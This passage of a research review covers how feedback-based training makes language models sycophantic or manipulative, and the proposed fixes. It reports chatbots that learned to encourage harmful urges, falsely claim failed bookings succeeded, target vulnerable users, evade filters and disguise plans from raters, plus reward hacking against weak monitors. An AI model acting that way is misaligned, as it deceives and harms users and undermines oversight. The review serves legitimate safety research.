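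Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss. Commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, and a group of experts with time to analyse it might have approved it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner expected agents trained this way to surpass their raters in many fields, since he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

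A theorem gives this hope limited support. If approval measures how much reward an expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, an agent that maximises immediate reward plus approval earns at least as much measured reward as the expert from every starting point. This doesn't guarantee real quality when the measure is wrong.

Larger steps give the agent more freedom to find good methods, but also more room to do harm or mislead the rater before anyone judges it. *MONA* advises making steps no larger than the rater can evaluate accurately. When a commenter on the blog post asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, one of the researchers suggested letting the agent take perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, before each rating, and letting the rater see the immediate result.

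The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them. They warned that training a capable agent against a weak monitor over a long horizon selects for behaviour the monitor misses, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

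### Pressure within a single answer

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding experiment, some agents trained with each method wrote programs that listed each test's input and returned the expected output. This was more common with ordinary training, and the researchers suppressed it with the penalty for long programs. They also state that MONA can't solve sycophancy when a model picks individual answers to match what users believe. An RLHF episode is usually a single answer, so there are no later rewards to remove, and MONA and ordinary training have the same objective if they use the same ratings.

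*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) addresses one kind of single-step sycophancy without changing the objective or the ratings. Its method acts on a trained model when a user pushes it to change an answer. Yang and Yeung argue that a good model should resist pressure that carries no evidence but update its answer when the user supplies real evidence, so a model that never changes its answer meets only the first requirement.

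To measure both, they built puzzles in which the model has to use signals of known reliability to work out which of two possibilities is true. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. A user then disagrees, and the puzzle states how reliable that user is, so the same words are evidence if the user is reliable but only pressure if the user guesses at random. Under pressure, Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, changed its answer 77% of the time. Changing the style of the prompt or the user's prestige had no such effect.

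The method runs the model once on the real prompt and once on a version that removes the pressure but keeps the evidence. It then replaces the first run's internal values with the second run's in four late layers of the network. Yang and Yeung call this a clamp. Like a path-specific objective, the clamp neutralises one influence, but it is the user's influence on the model's answer rather than the answer's influence on the rater.

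| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Pushing internal values in one fixed direction | 53% | 57% |
| Extra training in resisting pressure only | 100% | 1% |
| Clamp with two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Trained version with one run | 73% | 97% |

The third row shows a risk of training sycophancy away. The model learned to keep its position when challenged in phrasings it had never seen, but it also stopped responding to evidence.

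The two-run clamp's perfect score is not very surprising, because replacing the late internal values with those from a run without pressure should produce roughly the answer the model gives without pressure. A developer who could write the cleaned prompt could just use the model's answer to it. Yang and Yeung therefore present the two-run clamp as an upper bound and the one-run version, which needs no cleaned prompt, as the practical one. Its figures come from only 50 cases.

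They also tried the two-run clamp on ordinary multiple-choice questions with three model families. Without it, the models gave in to insistent users 58% to 90% of the time, and with it they never did. When the user pushed a wrong answer but a reliable source gave the right one, the models followed the source 57% to 73% of the time without the clamp and 68% to 87% with it. Clamping to values from a different question worked far less well, so the effect depended on the content of the matching run. The researchers had written some of the evidence themselves, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

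The method works best when pressure and evidence are in separate parts of a prompt, so that someone can delete the pressure and keep the evidence. Real users often combine them. If a user writes "I'm a cardiologist, and I'm certain that dose is wrong", the profession is both evidence about the dose and a source of pressure. Yang and Yeung expect the clamp to correct too much or too little in such cases, depending on what the cleaned prompt leaves out.

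## Experiments that changed the data or the reward model

Developers can also keep the usual objective and try to stop it from rewarding influence. They can filter the conversations they train on, add examples of better behaviour, give raters more information before they judge, or subtract points for flattery. Several of these fixes have worked well in experiments, but in other experiments the model learned a form of influence that the fix didn't catch.

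### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its own users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Each round of further training worked as follows:

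1. The chatbot talks to simulated users for one or two turns.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A learning algorithm makes the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings, each designed so that a harmful reply could earn a high rating:

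| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, and will enjoy it if they do | To leave out the drawbacks |
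| Political questions | A user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model gave almost no problematic replies, apart from some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to keep the stock records straight so that nobody would notice. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, another open model.

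Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took harmful advice were pleased with the results. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce manipulative behaviour when users reward it, but it does not show how often real users reward it.

### Targeting the few users who reward harm

In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users, whose profiles suggested independence, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while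 advising everyone else properly.

Some invented ratings show why training favours this:

| What the chatbot does | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages vulnerable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting earns the highest average, but only by 0.12 points. A developer who watched the average rating would see almost no change.

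Deleting user profiles from the data did not stop the chatbot from targeting vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues tested this in further runs, in which half of the users were vulnerable, and the chatbot used clues in the users' messages instead. If the clues were faint, it struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. When both groups opened with identical messages, 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users became harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with other users. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red.

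Paid raters offer better protection against targeting because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can then learn only the tricks that work on raters in general, unless raters talk to the model themselves and reveal something about their personalities.

### Safety data and filtered conversations

Williams and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harm. In one set of runs, they mixed publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, probably because the two kinds of data cover different situations. A model can therefore behave well on the safety examples and still exploit the users who reward it.

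The safety data improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but in the therapy setting it did little to make the model safer for vulnerable users. The tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

The other fix used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, as a judge to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. The researchers tried a judge with a general instruction to look for harm, one with a written set of principles, and one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples.

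Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is probably less harmful than letting someone travel without a ticket, but harder to notice. Although the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive, the judge still missed much of the nudging.

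Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking help and action advice, the judge missed many subtly manipulative conversations. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the bad examples, and the rest were borderline cases that it rated harmless. The model still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. It seems to have learned a general tendency from the borderline cases and produced more extreme replies than any of them contained. A stricter judge would help with the first problem, but fixing the second might require rejecting replies that look acceptable on their own.

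### Examples that teach a model to ignore opinions

Developers can also add training examples aimed at one fault. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach on the habit of repeating users' opinions. It studied Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, versions of them with extra training in following instructions. That extra training made the smallest model 26% more likely to give the answer that matched the user's view. The instruction training used worked examples rather than ratings, so a model can become sycophantic without any feedback channel. Changing how a model learns from ratings would not have prevented this.

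The researchers also gave the models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly every sum when the prompt included no user opinion, but the models tended to agree when a user claimed to believe the sum.

To correct this, Wei and colleagues built training examples from 17 public language datasets. Each example contains a claim known to be true or false and a user whose opinion of the claim is chosen at random. For instance, a professor denies that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the correct response is that it does. Because the user's opinion is unrelated to the correct answer, the model can learn to ignore it.

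After brief training on these examples, the models matched users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The three larger models also rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user believed, although the new examples contained no mathematics. This is a substantial success for a fix that needed little compute. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

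But the smallest model ended up agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to tell true claims from false ones. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell why some examples contradict the user and others agree, so it can't learn the intended rule. The researchers therefore filtered the examples for each model, removing those it got wrong when no opinion was included. One of the larger models behaved erratically without this step and almost perfectly with it. So the method may be unreliable on questions a model can barely answer, which are also the ones users have most difficulty checking.

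The improvement may also have been limited mainly to one subject. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, report that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language processing but did not fall on questions about philosophy or politics. This is consistent with the published reductions if those are averages over all three sets, because a fall of 20% on one set and none on the others averages about 7%. The training examples also came from language-processing tasks, so the model may have learned to ignore opinions mainly on that subject.

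Neither test included a user whose opinion was good evidence. Such a test matters because Yang and Yeung's model learned to resist all pressure and then almost stopped responding to evidence.

Training away a mild habit could be more valuable if it also prevented worse ones. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) explored whether models progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, that study used carefully designed sequences of training tasks and found the more serious behaviour only in very rare cases. A remedy for such rare behaviour is hard to test. If a model tampers once in 1,000 attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts without tampering to be 95% confident that a fix has lowered the rate.

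### Ratings given after the outcome

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so a model can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with a method called hindsight simulation. A user talks to the model and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing that result.

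In the main experiment, the researchers trained a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. For example, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution would ask which ones had it. The researchers scored the result as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase didn't meet the requirement. If the purchase met it, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the rater and simulated the outcomes.

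When Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true score fell to −0.71, which means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their needs. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on simulated outcomes gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true score of 0.18. The method still worked when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, with a true score of 0.12.

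Liang and colleagues then tested assistants based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Assistant trained on | Rating before | Rating after | True score | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is strong evidence for the method because it improved real people's decisions as well as the scores of simulated customers. It also shows the limits of immediate ratings, since people rated the two assistants almost the same before they knew the outcome. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

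Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On a general test of hallucination, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. When testers changed a user's stated preferences, the original model's answers shifted 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on simulated outcomes.

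Liang and colleagues argue that the method removes the incentive to mislead. The simulator doesn't see the conversation when it works out what a product is really like, so the assistant can't improve the product by lying about it. But raters also remember the conversation. If two assistants sell the same television and one is more charming, raters may still score that one higher. The supporting theorem doesn't address this, because it assumes that raters' choices depend only on the rewards they have observed. It shows that ratings approach the ideal as the simulation runs further into the future:

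$$\text{error} \le \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated steps, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

Hindsight also misses some mistakes. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing never learned whether they had missed a good product. An assistant could exploit this by talking customers out of buying, as the booking chatbot did. The assistant in the study evidently didn't do this consistently, or its true score would have been close to 0 instead of 0.43.

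A more general objection is that basing feedback on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking. In *MONA*'s loan experiment, the hack returned when the result of a decision was included in the approval for an earlier step. The shopping task avoids most of this danger because it ends with one purchase. But an assistant that advises someone for months could gradually persuade them to expect less. The simulated outcome would then look satisfactory to them, and hindsight ratings would reward the early conversations that lowered their standards.

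Hindsight simulation shows raters outcomes so that they can recognise false promises, while MONA withholds outcomes so that a hack can't earn approval by succeeding. Hindsight seems better when the result is easy to check, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Having raters forecast the outcome seems safer when an agent can make the result itself look better than it is. Liang and colleagues say that complex, multi-stage processes will need a more adaptive form of simulation.

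### Reward models with a bias removed

A developer who already has a biased reward model may be able to correct it without collecting new ratings. Papadatos and Freedman did this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. They trained the probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the values inside the reward model, then changed the reward to

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t),$$

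where $t$ is a prompt and its answer, $R$ is the original reward, $S$ is the probe's sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

To test the new reward, the researchers asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems. They said in some requests that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. A model that isn't sycophantic should be equally positive in both cases. For each request, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward, but less sycophantic under the reward with the penalty.

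This shows that a reward model can contain enough information to detect a fault that it rewards, but not that the penalty would keep working during training. The model that wrote the feedback was never trained on the new reward, so it couldn't have learned to write sycophantic answers that the probe would miss. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated world, a detector that seemed to work very well beforehand failed once an agent was trained against it.

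Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to delete biases instead of penalising them. To find the direction that represents length, for example, they average the reward model's internal values over long answers, subtract the average over short ones and scale the result to length 1. If this direction is $\mathbf{p}$ and the internal values for an answer are $\mathbf{h}$, the correction is

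$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The reward model then scores the answer from $\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}}$, which has no component along that direction. This resembles a path-specific objective inside the reward model. If flattery affected the score only through one such direction, deleting that direction would stop flattery from raising the score.

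The method worked for several simple biases in five reward models, some of them leading ones. Before the correction, for example, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this effect, and the models then preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The corrections didn't significantly reduce accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models.

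But Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy as a bias that resists this kind of correction. They suggest that such biases are mixed up with signs of quality and with one another, so removing one direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it. This suggests that Papadatos and Freedman's success with poems may not extend to sycophancy in general, though the findings don't directly conflict, since Papadatos and Freedman used a penalty and a narrower test.

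The study also found that earlier attempts to remove reward models' preference for long answers had overcorrected. Developers of several newer models had selected their training data for this purpose, but the models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Another approach is to train the reward model to resist a bias from the start. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers tested this by adding sycophantic phrases to part of the data. An ordinary reward model became less accurate on natural examples, particularly when the contamination was heavy. A reward model trained with the new method was less susceptible. However, flattery added as a recognisable phrase is probably easier to separate from quality than flattery that runs through a whole answer.

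### A better-informed rater is still on the path

Raters can also get help from another AI system that points out errors or warns of manipulation. This approach is called scalable oversight. Ward and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show why such help doesn't remove the control incentive:

```
action → rater's state → reward
action → helper's advice → rater's state → reward
```

Adding the helper leaves the original path through the rater in place and creates another, so the agent can now gain by deceiving the helper as well as the rater. Ward and colleagues add that the helper and the agent might work together to manipulate the rater, depending on what goals each has learned.

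The same argument applies if raters can inspect the agent's internal workings. Raters who notice that the agent is planning to deceive them may lower its reward, which gives the agent an incentive to disguise its plans. Williams and colleagues found a related problem when they asked some of their trained models to reason in writing before replying. The models nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, which could have misled a rater who trusted that reasoning.

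In the running example, flattery lowers the report's quality by 2 points, so it benefits the agent only if it raises the rater's leniency by more than 2 points. A helper whose warnings cut the gain in leniency from 5 points to 1 would therefore stop the agent from flattering, although the control incentive would remain. If the warnings cut the gain only to 3 points, a 40% reduction, the agent would still choose the flattering report.

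Because of this threshold, a fix can look useless until it is strong enough to work. It can also stop working if the agent gets better at flattery, whereas removing the path would protect the rater however skilled the agent became. If the agent can add compliments without lowering the quality of its work, even a slight increase in the rater's leniency makes flattery worthwhile.

### How small the payoff has to be

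Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when an imperfect reward makes a model more sycophantic. Under the standard objective, with $\beta$ again setting the strength of the penalty for drift, the best possible trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $r$ is the reward. Training therefore makes sycophantic answers more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for them than for answers that correct the user.

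Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 10% of the time, and agreeing always scores 0.5 points higher than correcting the user. With $\beta = 1$, training raises agreement to 15%. With $\beta = 0.1$, which lets the model drift much further from the original, agreement rises to 94%. If a better reward model cuts the advantage to 0.05 points, agreement with $\beta = 0.1$ falls back to 15%. A small reward advantage is therefore tolerable only if the developer limits how strongly training optimizes for it.

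A correction that makes honesty score higher than agreeing is much safer in this example. If correcting the user earns 0.5 points more, training with $\beta = 0.1$ reduces agreement from 10% to less than 0.1%.

However, training can increase sycophancy even when honest answers score higher on average. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic before training and the rest are corrections. Every correction scores 1, while 99% of sycophantic answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10, for an average of 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, training makes sycophantic answers slightly less common, but with $\beta = 1$ it raises them to about 90% of answers, nearly all of them the rare kind that scores 10. Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect of training in this way. A developer who tests a reward model only on typical sycophantic answers could miss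 the problem.

A model that is confident of the facts has some protection, because training can't amplify a behaviour the model never shows. But this protection may not be enough if the model shows the behaviour even rarely. If the original model agrees with the false belief once in 1,000 answers, an advantage of 0.5 points with $\beta = 0.1$ raises this to 13%.

In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. Their remedy penalises agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the example where agreeing earns 0.5 points more, the penalty is 0.5, which keeps agreement at the original 10% but doesn't lower it. The developer also needs to know when a user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

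None of these language-model experiments tests its fix against a path-specific or myopic objective on the same task. MONA's main comparisons kept the feedback the same, so they don't show whether better feedback would have worked as well. The closest comparison is Uesato and colleagues' test of a tampering detector against decoupled approval, which used small agents in a simulated world. The booking task would suit a similar test with language models, because the tool's log records whether each booking succeeded. Researchers could compare a filter, hindsight ratings and an objective that scores every reply as if the user knew what was in the log. A shorter planning horizon alone would make no difference in the therapy and political settings, where the chatbot gives only one reply.

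## What deployed systems and their users show

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI used the same kind of feedback from real people to train an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

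Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It finished the release the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

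In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model handled memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

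A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal favors a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while users' ratings favor the flattering answer by 2 points. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ points. Training then rewards flattery even though users' ratings haven't changed.

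OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. Users' approval therefore affected the release decision as well as the training, which is the kind of selection that Bengio and colleagues forbid. Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward would not have stopped approval from influencing the release decision.

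The episode fits the theory that ratings reward flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and reversed them together. Neither account reports a version trained without the new signal. The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so the update may have strengthened an existing influence.

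### What the remedies acted on

Most of the remedies that OpenAI announced concern testing:

| Remedy | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | The model in use |
| Rewrite the system prompt | Instructions to a trained model |
| Give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction | Feedback data and reward |
| Refine training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy | Training, with no details given |
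| Test for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch | Testing and selection |
| Let users choose between default personalities | The product |

In its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for MONA's short horizon, because MONA relies on a rater's forecast, whereas a thumbs-up only records what the user thinks of an answer. Feedback on long-term satisfaction might expose flattery that people come to regret, as hindsight ratings did with shoppers. It might also reward a model for changing what satisfies people, a risk that Carroll and colleagues associate with long horizons. OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

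Neither account mentions a myopic, path-specific or decoupled objective. OpenAI's description of its training suggests that each response is a separate episode. If so, a shorter horizon would have made no difference to the April update. A path-specific objective might have helped, but OpenAI would have needed to know how each user would have rated an answer without being flattered by it. Both accounts describe training in spring 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its methods since.

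### How people rate sycophantic advice

OpenAI gave no figures for how strongly users' ratings favour agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict that someone had described on a Reddit forum, where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had made either sycophantic or disapproving. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7:

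| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, repeated (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers also analysed the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

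The 0.46-point advantage and its confidence interval imply that a random participant who had talked to the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. A reward model that learned a preference of this size would score sycophantic answers about 0.37 points higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would then raise the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to roughly 80%. This is only an illustration, since each participant rated one adviser rather than comparing two, but it suggests that training can turn a mild preference into a large increase in sycophancy.

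The comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so the disapproving model must have condemned some people who had done little wrong. Those people had good reason to rate it poorly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that ratings reward bad advice, because in those the forum had judged the person to be at fault.

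These experiments assigned replies at random, so they show that sycophancy made people more confident that they were right and led them to give higher ratings. They don't show that the added confidence caused the higher ratings. People might rate an agreeable reply highly just because it is pleasant to read, without being persuaded by it. Separating these two causes would require controlling what people believe while they read, which is also what makes path-specific effects hard to measure.

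Two simple protections did little to reduce the replies' influence. Telling participants that an AI had written a reply made them think less of it, but they were just as easily swayed. Changing the tone between warm and machine-like had no significant effect on how far a reply changed their judgement. A developer who penalised gushing language could therefore leave the more harmful part of sycophancy in place.

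Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had condemned. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. Wei and colleagues found that instruction training without ratings can also make a model sycophantic. The sycophantic replies in the imagined conflicts came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the reward signal added in April 2025 can't have caused them.

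### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Social media companies have faced a similar problem for longer. Their ranking algorithms learn from engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies, which may not match what people would choose on reflection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined what would happen if Twitter ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead.

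In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it. The researchers used these answers to assemble a third feed of the ten tweets each person wanted most.

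Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and made people feel worse about the other side. Users valued the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political content.

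The stated-preference feed was happier than the engagement feed and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and hostile, but nearly all of this reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both feeds, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the feeds. People who choose their own content may therefore end up with a calmer feed that mostly agrees with them.

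The researchers could avoid this side effect by changing how they broke ties. Many tweets had the same score because users could only answer yes, no or indifferent. Choosing the less hostile tweet in a tie greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving people more content from their own side. This version combines users' own wishes with the designer's judgement about what is good for them.

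The tweets and the people were real, but Twitter never used the new feed. The researchers built it by reordering tweets that participants had already rated. They had only about 18 different tweets from which to choose ten, because an average of 2.35 tweets appeared in both of the original ten-tweet feeds (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, preprint). No algorithm trained on the survey answers, so none could learn how to influence them. Participants answered after reading the tweets, so a tweet could still sway its own rating. The audit therefore supports choosing a better source of reward, but it doesn't test an objective that ignores effects through the user.

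Many platforms already predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings, according to 18 experts from seven platforms at a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues. The experts also agreed that this can help retain users. Engagement still dominates the rankings, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because companies that sell advertising want people to stay longer.

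### Misreading users or changing them

The type of engagement also matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. It compared the values each person professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

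Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, while replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. Only 6.8% of engagements were replies, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had that weight and every other engagement counted as one like, replies would outweigh all other engagements combined.

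There is little evidence for this explanation. The researchers didn't test it causally, and their records of individual behaviour contain only 961 engagements by 149 people, of which an estimated 65 or so are replies. If the explanation is right, X could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight. That would correct the reward, but the system's choices could still affect its reward by influencing the user.

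The same correlations could arise in two ways. An algorithm might treat an angry reply as a sign of interest and keep showing posts that the user dislikes. Or it might make users angrier over time because angry users reply more, much as the simulated recommenders made people's tastes more predictable. Only the second would involve influence on the user's state, and distinguishing the two requires an experiment that follows people over time rather than a snapshot of their feeds. One such experiment on Facebook and Instagram, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' political hostility over up to three months. It didn't measure whether ranking also changes what people post, and therefore what everyone else sees.
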